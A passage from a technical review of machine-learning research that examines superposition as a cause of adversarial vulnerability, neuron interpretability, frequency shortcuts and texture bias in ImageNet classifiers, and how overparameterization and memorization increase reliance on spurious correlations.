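Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated how the arrangement of features determines the best attack. In the simplest version of their toy task, each input value is the evidence for one class, and the label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses these values into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score for each class. The researchers could recompute the true class after every perturbation, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's prediction but not the true class.

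Let vᵢ be the direction of class i, along which the network both stores and reads the evidence for that class. An attack that tries to turn class s into class t then works as follows:

1. Changing each input i by δᵢ moves the compressed representation by the sum of all δᵢvᵢ.
2. The score of t minus the score of s rises by the sum of all δᵢ · vᵢᵀ(vₜ − vₛ).
3. For a given total distance, this sum is largest when each δᵢ is proportional to vᵢᵀ(vₜ − vₛ).

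Two networks that each store three features in two dimensions can have different weaknesses if the features' directions differ. In the first network, class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1), and class 3 lies between them at (0.71, 0.71). The best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the three inputs in the proportions −1, 1 and 0. In the second network, class 3 is at (0.71, −0.71) instead, and the proportions are −1, 1 and −1.41. The largest change is then to the evidence for class 3, which is neither the original answer nor the target of the attack.

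The perturbations that projected gradient descent (PGD) found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction given by this formula, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula is the gradient of the score difference in a linear network and holds whether or not the features overlap.

It is more informative to vary the crowding. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget. In a related test, the researchers measured the share of inputs that networks classified correctly under attack:

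| Size of the compressed layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes makes the task harder as well as more crowded, but the table includes a comparison that separates these effects. Accuracy under attack was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions, so crowding does cause vulnerability in this toy task.

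Correlation between inputs also affects whether attacks transfer between networks. With independent inputs, networks with different starting parameters arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network fooled another. When evidence for neighbouring classes tended to appear together, the networks reached nearly the same arrangement, apart from rotation, and 98% of attacks transferred. Rotating all the directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so the same perturbation works on each network.

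### Evidence from real classifiers

Gorton and Lewis could not adjust superposition in a real classifier, so they varied robustness instead. They compared a ResNet-18 trained normally on ImageNet with others trained adversarially with three different budgets. For each network, they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a large learned set. With the same number of directions, the approximations were more accurate for more robust networks.

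Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for it. Adversarial training might instead leave activations that vary in fewer ways overall, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features were in just as much superposition.

The researchers also counted how many of the learned directions were active on each image. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks disturb many features at once. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) raised it only to 128, although it often fools ordinary networks. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also need more directions to describe any unusual image, attacked or not.

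Stevinson and colleagues controlled the crowding in one layer of a real classifier by placing a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers and training the whole network on small photographs. They used only the class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would shift the scores of all the remaining classes. In one example, a perturbation that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

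Part of this pattern follows automatically from the layer having only two dimensions. All ten scores depend on the same two numbers, so an attack can hardly raise one score without moving the others in roughly the predicted way. The correlation therefore describes the form of the attacks but doesn't measure how easily they succeed.

The attack's success hardly depended on the width of the layer. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of up to two brightness levels reduced accuracy from 57.6% to 11.5% with a two-dimensional layer and from 89.1% to 13.8% with a ten-dimensional one, reversing about 80% and 85% of correct answers. The wider network was still easy to fool even though little crowding among its classes remained. Its class directions had an average overlap of 0.12, about the same as the 0.11 for ten directions pointing as far away from each other as possible.

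Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that vulnerability is not a general effect of low capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images did improve with the wider layer. But the figures also suggest that overlap between class directions is not the main reason real networks are vulnerable, though crowding in earlier layers might still be. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

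### Dropping weak features

Adversarial training might reduce superposition because it removes non-robust features. Elimadi (2026) tested this in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using the toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2, so that the 70 weak features would act as non-robust ones. At each of four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 features. At the two highest sparsity levels, a network with ordinary training dropped none.

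When an adversary can change a feature at will, trying to restore it only adds to the network's error, so the network does better by ignoring it. It then has fewer features to store, which reduces superposition.

The chosen numbers make this outcome almost certain. The adversary's budget is 10% of the average input length. At the highest sparsity, about three strong features are present at a time, with values around 5.7, so the budget is about 0.95. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the adversary can easily erase it or make it appear. The task also has no labels, whereas Ilyas and colleagues defined non-robust features by their ability to predict a label. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels because adversarial training dropped more features than ordinary training at those levels.

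Still, the result suggests another explanation for the experiments on ResNet-18. Dropping non-robust features could both make a network more robust and reduce superposition, in which case the lower superposition would not be the cause of the robustness.

Stevinson and colleagues argue that a feature's robustness depends on how its direction relates to the directions that separate the classes. In their account, the same feature can be robust if it is perpendicular to those directions and fragile if it overlaps with them. The weak features in Elimadi's data were fragile before any network had stored them, so both the data and the way a network arranges features can affect robustness.

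The fixed-target experiment is harder to explain by interference alone, because new networks learned to classify ordinary images from the perturbations. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations combine useful features that interfere with the target. But if those features were unrelated to the target class, it isn't clear why training on them would help a new network recognize that class.

### Surplus and shortage

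According to the capacity account, a network with room to fit almost any labels also has room for weak and unintended signals. According to the interference account, the problem is that the network has too few dimensions for the features it has learned. Both can be true of the same network. Stevinson and colleagues' transformers had tens of millions of parameters, far more than the number of training images, but some had to pass everything they had learned about ten classes through two dimensions. An ordinary ResNet-18 computes the scores of 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions.

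Having many parameters could even cause the shortage of room in a network's layers, because the network can then detect many weak features, each of which helps a little, and must fit them all in. So larger networks are not necessarily less crowded. Stevinson and colleagues expect the number of learned features to grow with network size.

To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to add dimensions without letting the network learn more features. The network should then become more robust if interference causes its vulnerability, but not if surplus capacity does. Widening the whole network isn't a suitable test because a wider network can also learn more features. The narrow-layer experiment comes closer, and its result is evidence against a shortage of dimensions, at least in the last layer. However, Mądry and colleagues found that small networks failed at adversarial training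 while larger ones succeeded, which is easier to explain by a shortage than by a surplus.

Weight decay offers another test because the two accounts predict opposite effects on robustness. It can limit memorization, so it should make networks more robust if surplus capacity is the problem. But it also tends to concentrate activations in fewer dimensions, which should make networks easier to fool if interference is the problem. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay in CIFAR-10 transformers without a narrow layer, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual attack patterns rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Comparing attack success rates in these networks at each level of weight decay would show which prediction is right.

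### Do single neurons mix unrelated features?

Superposition became popular partly because it explained neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata examined the positive and negative halves of neurons' activations separately in the language model Qwen3-32B. About 90% of these halves had one main job, and another 7% had two related ones. The exact share depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

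The essay also reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, had been easy to interpret. After Cammarata changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, with the same network size and training data. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated things. If this holds generally, a network with limited capacity may merge similar features instead of making unrelated ones share neurons, and an adversary would have less interference between unrelated features to exploit.

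According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

Two later studies of language models support the central observation. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most neurons in a Qwen3.6 model have a single or dominant function, though some have several. Owen Lewis co-wrote both this paper and the 2025 paper that attributes adversarial examples to superposition. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output and reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at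 once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

These results do not rule out interference under adversarial attack. Superposition works because features rarely occur together in ordinary data, so interference should be rare in ordinary text even when many features share neurons. An adversary, however, looks for the rare combinations of features that do interfere.

Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialized blocks raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 open models and found that the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. Sparse activity is still compatible with superposition, since the toy networks stored the most features when their inputs were sparse.

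Features can also overlap when each neuron responds to only one concept. Chan (2024), in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes neurons that respond to several concepts from superposition, which concerns the numbers of features and dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream, the list of values that its blocks read from and add to, but not in the neurons inside the blocks.

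Similarly, a ResNet-18 image classifier cannot place its 1,000 class directions at right angles to one another in 512 dimensions, however clear its neurons are. But the unavoidable overlap is small, about 0.03 for a typical pair if the network spreads the directions evenly.

Comparing the two versions of InceptionV1 would test more directly than any of the language-model results whether mixing unrelated features in the same neurons makes an image classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples. Both versions have the same size and training data, but the modified version's last-layer neurons separate concepts much more clearly. If mixing features makes a classifier vulnerable, the modified version should be harder to fool.

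## Frequency shortcuts in ImageNet models

A frequency shortcut is a small set of spatial frequencies that is enough by itself for a network to recognize a class. A network might need most of the spectrum to recognize a wagon but only a few frequencies to recognize a zebra. The filtering experiments described earlier would not reveal this difference, because they mostly report averages over all classes.

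### Removing one frequency at a time

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, searched for such sets class by class. (This is a group at the University of Twente, not the Wang and colleagues who linked high-frequency components to random labels.) Their method has four steps:

1. Take the images of one class and remove a single frequency from all of them.
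2. Record how much the network's loss rises.
3. Repeat this for every frequency, and keep the 5% whose removal raises the loss most.
4. Filter all test images, whatever their class, so that only these frequencies remain, and let the network classify them.

The true positive rate is then the share of the class's own images that the network still recognizes, and the false positive rate is the share of other images that it now assigns to the class. High values of both indicate a shortcut, because these frequencies lead the network to predict the class almost regardless of what the image shows.

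The researchers trained several networks on ImageNet-10, a subset with ten classes. Three of the classes gave these rates (true positives / false positives):

| Network and training | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 80% / 12% | 54% / 19% | 80% / 4% |
| ResNet50 | 16% / 5% | 70% / 23% | 42% / 4% |
| VGG16 | 6% / 5% | 70% / 42% | 66% / 4% |
| ResNet18, AutoAugment | 26% / 1% | 18% / 6% | 22% / 1% |
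| ResNet18, AugMix | 16% / 1% | 88% / 24% | 34% / 3% |
| ResNet18, stylized images | 6% / 0% | 6% / 6% | 98% / 55% |

Data augmentation usually reduced some shortcuts but strengthened or created others. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, weakened the shortcut for zebras and strengthened the one for container ships. Training on stylized images, whose textures come from paintings, removed both but created a very strong shortcut for Siamese cats, apparently based on shape. AutoAugment weakened all three, but accuracy on unfiltered images fell from 92% to 86%.

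The larger ResNet50 seemed to lose the zebra shortcut and gain one for airliners (54% / 22%). The researchers conclude that more capacity does not reliably prevent shortcuts. They also filtered images with the frequencies found for the ResNet18 trained on stylized images and tested a vision transformer on them. It recognized 82% of the Siamese cats and 92% of the container ships. The researchers say the shortcuts transferred between architectures. This fits the result for Siamese cats, but the ResNet18 had recognized only 6% of the container ships from those frequencies, so it had no container-ship shortcut to transfer.

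Experiments with artificial images showed that the training data influence which frequencies a network uses first. In each of four datasets, one class contained waves from a single frequency band, which varied between datasets from the lowest quarter of the spectrum to the highest. A ResNet18 always learned this class first, even when its waves were in the highest band. This does not contradict spectral bias, which concerns the frequency of the function a network learns, not spatial frequency in images.

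The zebra shortcut shows in the network's errors. The network classified a person in zebra-striped clothes as a zebra with 99.8% confidence. It classified a picture of a horse as an ox, and a blend of 60% of that picture with 40% of the picture of the person as a zebra with 97% confidence.

The evidence that this shortcut harms generalization is weaker. The researchers collected paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ten related classes, and counted "zebra" as the correct answer for a horse. ResNet18 gave that answer for 3% of the horses, compared with an average of 37% correct across the ten classes. This low score is hard to interpret because "ox" is arguably as good an answer for a horse as "zebra". The networks trained with AutoAugment or stylized images had much weaker zebra shortcuts, but they never answered "zebra" for a horse.

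### A coarse-to-fine search

Removing one frequency at a time can miss frequencies that substitute for each other. If either of two frequencies is enough to identify a class, removing only one barely raises the loss, so both seem irrelevant. The method would also take an estimated 354 days for one ResNet18 on the full ImageNet.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, reduced this to about nine days by testing whole sets of frequencies together:

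1. Divide the spectrum of a 224 by 224 image into patches of 56 by 56 frequencies, and keep a random 60% of the patches. Do this 500 times to get 500 candidate sets.
2. Filter a sample of training images with each candidate, and measure the network's loss separately for every class.
3. For each class, keep the candidates with the lowest loss.
4. Divide the surviving sets into smaller patches, again keep a random 60%, and repeat the test. The patch width falls to 28, 14, 8, 4 and finally 2.

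Six rounds leave about 0.6⁶ = 4.7% of the spectrum. The best final set for each class then filters the test images. Much of the saving comes from step 2, because one pass through the images scores a candidate for all 1,000 classes at once.

On ImageNet-10, the new search found strong shortcuts that the older one had missed. The table gives the share of each class that the network recognized from about 5% of the frequencies:

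| Class | ResNet18, one at a time | ResNet18, new search | ResNet50, one at a time | ResNet50, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 8% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Siamese cat | 80% | 98% | 42% | 94% |
| Ox | 2% | 90% | 0% | 76% |
| Tailed frog | 14% | 78% | 0% | 46% |
| Zebra | 80% | 70% | 16% | 78% |
| Container ship | 54% | 76% | 70% | 82% |

ResNet50 also used the frequency shortcut for the zebra class, but the older search missed it. The apparent benefit of a larger network for that class was therefore an artefact of the search method.

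For the full ImageNet, the researchers used four ready-trained networks: two ResNets, the vision transformer ViT-B, and CCT, a compact transformer that first processes the image with convolutions. They called a class a shortcut class if the network recognized more than a chosen share of its filtered images. Out of 1,000 classes, the numbers were:

| Share of filtered images recognized | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | ViT-B | CCT |
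|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | 343 | 421 | 520 | 781 |
| Over 30% | 116 | 149 | 183 | 408 |
| Over 50% | 22 | 33 | 54 | 142 |
| Over 70% | 7 | 5 | 7 | 34 |
| Over 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Both convolutional networks and transformers therefore have some frequency shortcuts, but few of those this search found are strong. The researchers chose the search's settings partly for speed and acknowledge that it may miss strong shortcuts.

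Network size has no consistent effect on frequency shortcuts. ResNet50 had more weak shortcuts than ResNet18 but slightly fewer strong ones. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 recognized six classes at least 60% of the time from about 15% of the frequencies, compared with three for ResNet34 and two for ResNet50, but the shortcut for airplanes grew stronger as the networks got larger.

ResNet18's only class above 90% was "window screen". The network recognized 66% of the complete images in this class and 94% of the filtered ones. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio infer that it relies mainly on a few frequencies and has not learned other properties of window screens. Alternatively, the filter might make many kinds of picture resemble a mesh, because an image built from a few waves tends to look like a regular pattern. The 2025 criterion ignores false positives, which the 2023 method counted. Checking how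 often the network labels other filtered images "window screen" would distinguish between the two explanations.

The method also shows only that a set of frequencies is sufficient for recognizing a class. A network that needs just 5% of the spectrum could equally be described as robust to missing information. The result also depends on how much of the spectrum the filter keeps. After three rounds of the search, 22% of the spectrum remained, the images looked almost unchanged, and between 642 and 890 classes passed the 50% threshold.

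The shortcut frequencies for a class can also vary between runs. Five runs on CIFAR-10 yielded different sets of waves, but the filtered images looked similar. For airplanes, they contained stripes in different orientations. A shortcut is probably better understood as a visual pattern that several sets of waves can produce.

### Corrupted photographs and renditions

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio found that how well networks recognize shortcut classes in out-of-distribution data, compared with other classes, depends on how the images have changed. Networks recognized shortcut classes better than other classes on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to photographs. They recognized shortcut classes worse on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 classes, and about as well as other classes on a set of black-and-white sketches.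 If shortcuts generally harmed a network, shortcut classes should have done worse on all three datasets.

The researchers' explanation is that most of the shortcuts correspond to textures. Corruptions preserve much of an object's texture, while a cartoon may have none of it.

The result for corrupted images is weak evidence that shortcuts help, because the same classes were also easier on ordinary photographs. A class with a distinctive appearance is likely to stay recognizable under both a fog effect and a filter. The result for renditions is more informative, because shortcut classes did better on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, so their lower accuracy on renditions can't be explained by those classes being harder in general. The reversal appeared in all three runs of the search. It largely disappeared when the filters kept 22% of the spectrum, although shortcut classes still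 lost more accuracy than other classes between photographs and renditions.

CCT shows that a network can have many shortcuts and still generalize well:

| Test images | ResNet50 | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.1% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet-v2, a newer test set collected in the same way | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 48.9% | 57.7% |

CCT had about four times as many classes above the 50% threshold as ResNet50, but its accuracy on corrupted images was 9 percentage points higher. It also recognized its strongest shortcut classes better from full images than from filtered ones, whereas the other three networks did better on the filtered ones. CCT apparently used the shortcut frequencies without neglecting other frequencies. The researchers suggest that such reliance is harmful only when it keeps a network from learning other features. Comparing two networks can't establish this, because they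 also differ in architecture and came from different sources.

### Shortcut classes under attack

When the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) could change each pixel by up to 4 of the 255 brightness levels, all four networks kept higher accuracy on shortcut classes than on the others, especially on classes with strong shortcuts. CCT, which had the most shortcuts, was also the most robust. These FGSM results fit least well with the idea that unintended features and adversarial examples have a common cause. If high capacity leads networks to unintended signals, and those signals make them easy to fool, the attack should have done the most damage to shortcut classes.

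Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio argue that adversarial noise hardly alters textures. This is plausible for a pattern such as zebra stripes, because a change of 4 levels is far too small to erase them. A shortcut based on such a texture would be an unintended but robust feature, unlike the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues isolated.

FGSM is a weak test, however. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that FGSM was designed to demonstrate the linearity of networks and should never be the only attack in an evaluation. In the earlier smoothing experiment, projected gradient descent (PGD) left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network far less accurate than FGSM did. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that adding one small random step before the gradient step made FGSM stronger against every model tested.

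A weak attack also tends to do less damage to accuracy on easy classes. If a network is very confident about an image, one FGSM step may not be enough to change its answer, whatever features it used. Under PGD, accuracy might fall close to zero for both groups, leaving no difference between them. The FGSM result is therefore evidence against the claim that shortcut classes are especially fragile, but it doesn't show that shortcuts protect a network.

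### Shortcuts at low frequencies

People can see some frequency shortcuts, such as a zebra's stripes, and not all shortcuts consist of fine detail. The one for Siamese cats seemed to be based on shape. The filter only lets researchers find such patterns without first guessing what they look like.

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found harmful shortcuts at the low end of the spectrum. They studied tasks such as classifying tissue slides, textiles and ground surfaces, where the useful information lies in fine, repeated patterns. Networks trained on full images based most of their decisions on a few low frequencies, which the researchers associate with background properties such as shading and camera effects. Removing these frequencies from both the training and test images raised accuracy on ordinary test data by up to 10% in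 these tasks, but by only 0.6% on CIFAR-10.

A network that used the best predictor would not improve when it lost information. These networks had enough capacity to use the finer patterns, and did so once the low frequencies were removed, but before that they relied on a signal that was easier to learn. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks over-rely on features that are easy to extract. Size made little difference among the networks trained from scratch, which had 2.5 to 25.6 million parameters. Some large pretrained models reduced the problem but could still be less accurate than a small network trained on the filtered images.

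The gains on out-of-distribution data were larger, up to 40% for images with artificial fog. Part of this gain probably came from removing the fog itself, because fog consists mostly of low frequencies and the researchers filtered those out after adding it. Photographs from a new setting, such as water or rock instead of grass, avoid this problem, and the same filtering raised accuracy on them by 8% in one test and 4% in another.

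### Texture against shape

The claim that ImageNet networks depend on texture predates the search for frequency shortcuts. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks classified the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks' answers matched the texture 77.9% of the time for ResNet-50, 82.8% for VGG-16 and 57.1% for AlexNet.

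The researchers then replaced the texture of every ImageNet training image with the style of a random painting. A ResNet-50 trained on these images followed shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% after ordinary training. They conclude that the bias comes from the training data and not from the architecture. Another experiment suggests that ordinary ImageNet encourages the bias because small patches are often enough to classify its images. A modified ResNet-50 that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without information about their arrangement, still included the correct class in its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary images. When the model was trained and tested on stylized images, the figure was only 10.0%.

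Training on ordinary and stylized images together also reduced the ImageNet-C error score from 76.7 to 69.3. This does not necessarily conflict with the good performance of texture-based shortcut classes on the same benchmark, because Geirhos and colleagues compared differently trained networks, while the shortcut study compared classes within one network. Stylized training might also help simply by making the images more varied.

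Burgert and colleagues object to the design of the mixed images. The textures often carried parts of the original object's outline, and they covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture class more space. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. In Burgert and colleagues' removal test, described at the start of the report, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 28% without local shape, while people kept 98% and 76%.

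A network can show a texture bias when shape and texture conflict but not when texture is removed. The conflict test measures which cue is stronger, while the removal test measures whether the network can still classify images correctly without texture. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each class. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, shape contributes 2 points to "cat" and texture 3, and no other class gets more than 1. If the picture has a cat's shape and an elephant's skin, "elephant" wins by 3 to 2. If the texture is smoothed away instead, "cat" still wins by 2 to 1. A network that scored every image this way would always follow texture when the cues conflict, yet lose no accuracy when texture is removed.

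Some of the remaining disagreement is about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with many bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would treat the outline of each bottle as local shape. Both studies find that standard networks need little information about the overall arrangement of an object. When Burgert and colleagues cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, the ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy.

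The removal test has its own weaknesses. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. The network's scores of 80% and 28% therefore do not come from equally severe changes. Shuffling also creates artificial edges. In a control with an 8 by 8 grid, copying only these edges onto intact images reduced the ResNet-50's score to 54%, while shuffling reduced it to 7%, so the edges explain only part of the loss.

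Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested a third design, which used separate images for shape and texture. They first showed that the mixed images are unclear. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose any of their usual classes, they named the shape class for only 4% of the mixed images and the texture class for 21%. The reported preference for texture is therefore based on a minority of answers. With the new images, the texture preference of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 0.77 to 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference.

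This balance depends partly on the choice of classes, because Kim and colleagues picked ten that people recognize mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture. Their comparison of 32 differently trained ResNet-50s is less affected by this choice. The more accurate networks tended to be better at recognizing both cues, so a stronger response to texture did not indicate a worse network.

Newer models seem to represent shape well. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether the internal values of recent vision transformers separate objects from their background. In several models, randomizing the textures did not impair this separation. The result held for models trained with labels, without labels and with text. However, a model may represent shape without using it to choose a class.

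Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio call frequency shortcuts "an explicit cause" of texture bias in ImageNet models, but their experiments don't establish this. They never removed a shortcut during training to see whether the preference for texture disappeared, and the shortcuts may just be the same preference measured in another way. Strong shortcuts are also limited to a small share of the classes, which fits better with the class-by-class results of Burgert and colleagues. They found that a ResNet-50 relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of ImageNet classes. The model relied unusually little on local shape for classes such as spider's webs, stone walls and zebras.

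## Network size, memorization and spurious correlations

The networks in the shortcut studies differed in more than size. Testing whether capacity itself makes a network rely on unwanted features requires enlarging one kind of model while keeping its training data the same. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) did this with two image datasets in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from other colours, and most of the blond people were women. The other, Waterbirds, is the set of bird photographs described at the start of the report, in which most backgrounds match the bird.

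Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. The worst-group error is the highest error rate among the four. To lower it, the researchers upweighted the small groups by dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the training set. Blond men make up about 0.85% of the CelebA training set, so each one counted about 118 times as much as in ordinary training.

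For CelebA, they made a ResNet-10 up to 96 times as wide. For Waterbirds, they left a pretrained ResNet-18 unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on random combinations of its outputs, using up to 10,000 combinations. The worst-group errors were:

| Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, networks that fit all training images | 0% | over 60% |
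| Waterbirds, 90 random combinations | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all training images | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The large CelebA networks correctly classified every blond man in the training set but misclassified most new ones. Average test error still fell as the models grew, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model.

Without upweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size. Small models therefore also had the bias under ordinary training, but upweighting reduced it in them and stopped working as models grew.

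### The solution with the fewest memorized examples

A large model could learn the intended feature and memorize the few examples that this feature misclassifies. To find out why it doesn't, Sagawa and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 3,000 examples with 100 core inputs, which depend on the label, and 100 spurious inputs, which depend on an attribute that matches the label 90% of the time. The core inputs are much noisier, so their sum gives the right label about 84% of the time, while the sum of the spurious inputs identifies the attribute almost without error.

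A model that relies on the spurious inputs has to memorize the 300 examples in which the attribute and the label disagree, while one that relies on the core inputs has to memorize about 480 examples in which noise makes those inputs misleading. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours whichever solution needs less memorization, which here is the spurious one. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%.

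The number of examples each solution must memorize also explains when size stops being harmful. If the attribute matches the label only half the time, the spurious solution requires memorizing 1,500 examples, while the core solution still requires only about 480. Large models then had a lower worst-group error than any small model. They also did best when the researchers replaced the spurious inputs with noise.

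They made the argument exact for a linear model with one core input, one spurious input and a large number of pure noise inputs. With enough noise inputs, each example's noise is nearly perpendicular to every other's, so the model can use it to fix one answer without affecting the rest. Each example memorized in this way adds to the squared size of the weights. For some positive constants c₁, c₂ and c₃, and noise vectors of squared length σ²:

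- some model that ignores the core input has squared weights of at most c₁ + c₂ · (number of exceptions) / σ²;
- every model that ignores the spurious input has squared weights of at least c₃ · (number of training examples) / σ².

Gradient descent on the logistic loss moves towards the separating model with the smallest weights. If exceptions are rare, that model relies on the spurious input. Upweighting the exceptions doesn't help, because it doesn't change which separating model has the smallest weights. The researchers prove that the worst-group error can then be at least two thirds, compared with less than a quarter for a model without noise inputs. The theorem requires that exceptions make up no more than one example in 2,001, far below the 10% in the simulation.

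Discarding most of the majority examples does change the solution. The researchers cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set, and trained on that subset without upweighting. A large network had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best small network trained on all of the data with upweighting. On the subset, larger networks had lower worst-group and average errors. The harm from size therefore depended on the mix of training examples, and the large networks were capable of learning hair colour.

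### Ninety ordinary examples and ten exceptions

In Sagawa and colleagues' simulation, the core inputs are noisy, so every solution involves some memorization. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can fail even when the core input is reliable. Its inputs have a core part that depends on the label, a spurious part that matches the label in 90% of the training examples, and example-specific noise. The researchers multiply the spurious part by five, so the model learns it faster.

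Without the example-specific part, a model trained in the ordinary way learned the spurious input first and classified the majority correctly. The remaining loss then came from the exceptions. The model could reduce it only by shifting weight to the core input, and it ended up classifying new exceptions correctly. With the example-specific part, training began the same way, but the model memorized the exceptions, and the loss reached zero while the model still relied on the spurious input.

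A set of 100 training examples makes the difference easy to calculate. Let the core input be ±1 and always equal the label. Let the spurious input be ±5 and have the same sign as the label in 90 examples. Each example also has its own details, a pattern perpendicular to all the others. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights, finds the perfect fit with the smallest weights. The contributions below are for a new example, whose details the model has never seen:

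| Training examples | Length of each example's details | Contribution of core input | Contribution of spurious input | New exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 ordinary, 10 exceptions | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | correct |
| 90 ordinary, 10 exceptions | 1 | 0.97 | 0.02 | correct |
| 90 ordinary, 10 exceptions | 10 | 0.28 | 0.56 | wrong |
| 10 ordinary, 10 exceptions | 10 | 0.17 | 0.00 | correct |

In the third row, the core input contributes 0.28 towards the right answer for each of the ten training exceptions, the spurious input contributes −0.56, and the memorized details contribute 1.28. The total is 1, which equals the target, so there is no error and no gradient to increase the weight on the core input. A new exception has no memorized details, so its total is −0.28 and the answer is wrong.

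The last row shows the effect of discarding 80 ordinary examples. The model still memorizes, with details contributing 0.83 to each training example, but it no longer uses the spurious input. Memorization is harmful here only when a spurious feature fits most of the data.

Bayat and colleagues prove a general result for linear models with very weak weight decay. As the training set grows, predictions for new examples follow the core input if there are no example-specific inputs, and the spurious input if there are enough of them. They also describe a regression task with noisy targets in which memorization can be harmless. Weak example-specific inputs let the model absorb the noise in narrow spikes at the training points and follow the true curve elsewhere. Stronger ones kept it from learning the whole curve. Without any such inputs, the model had to bend its curve to fit the noise, and it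 generalized badly.

### Removing the reward for memorization

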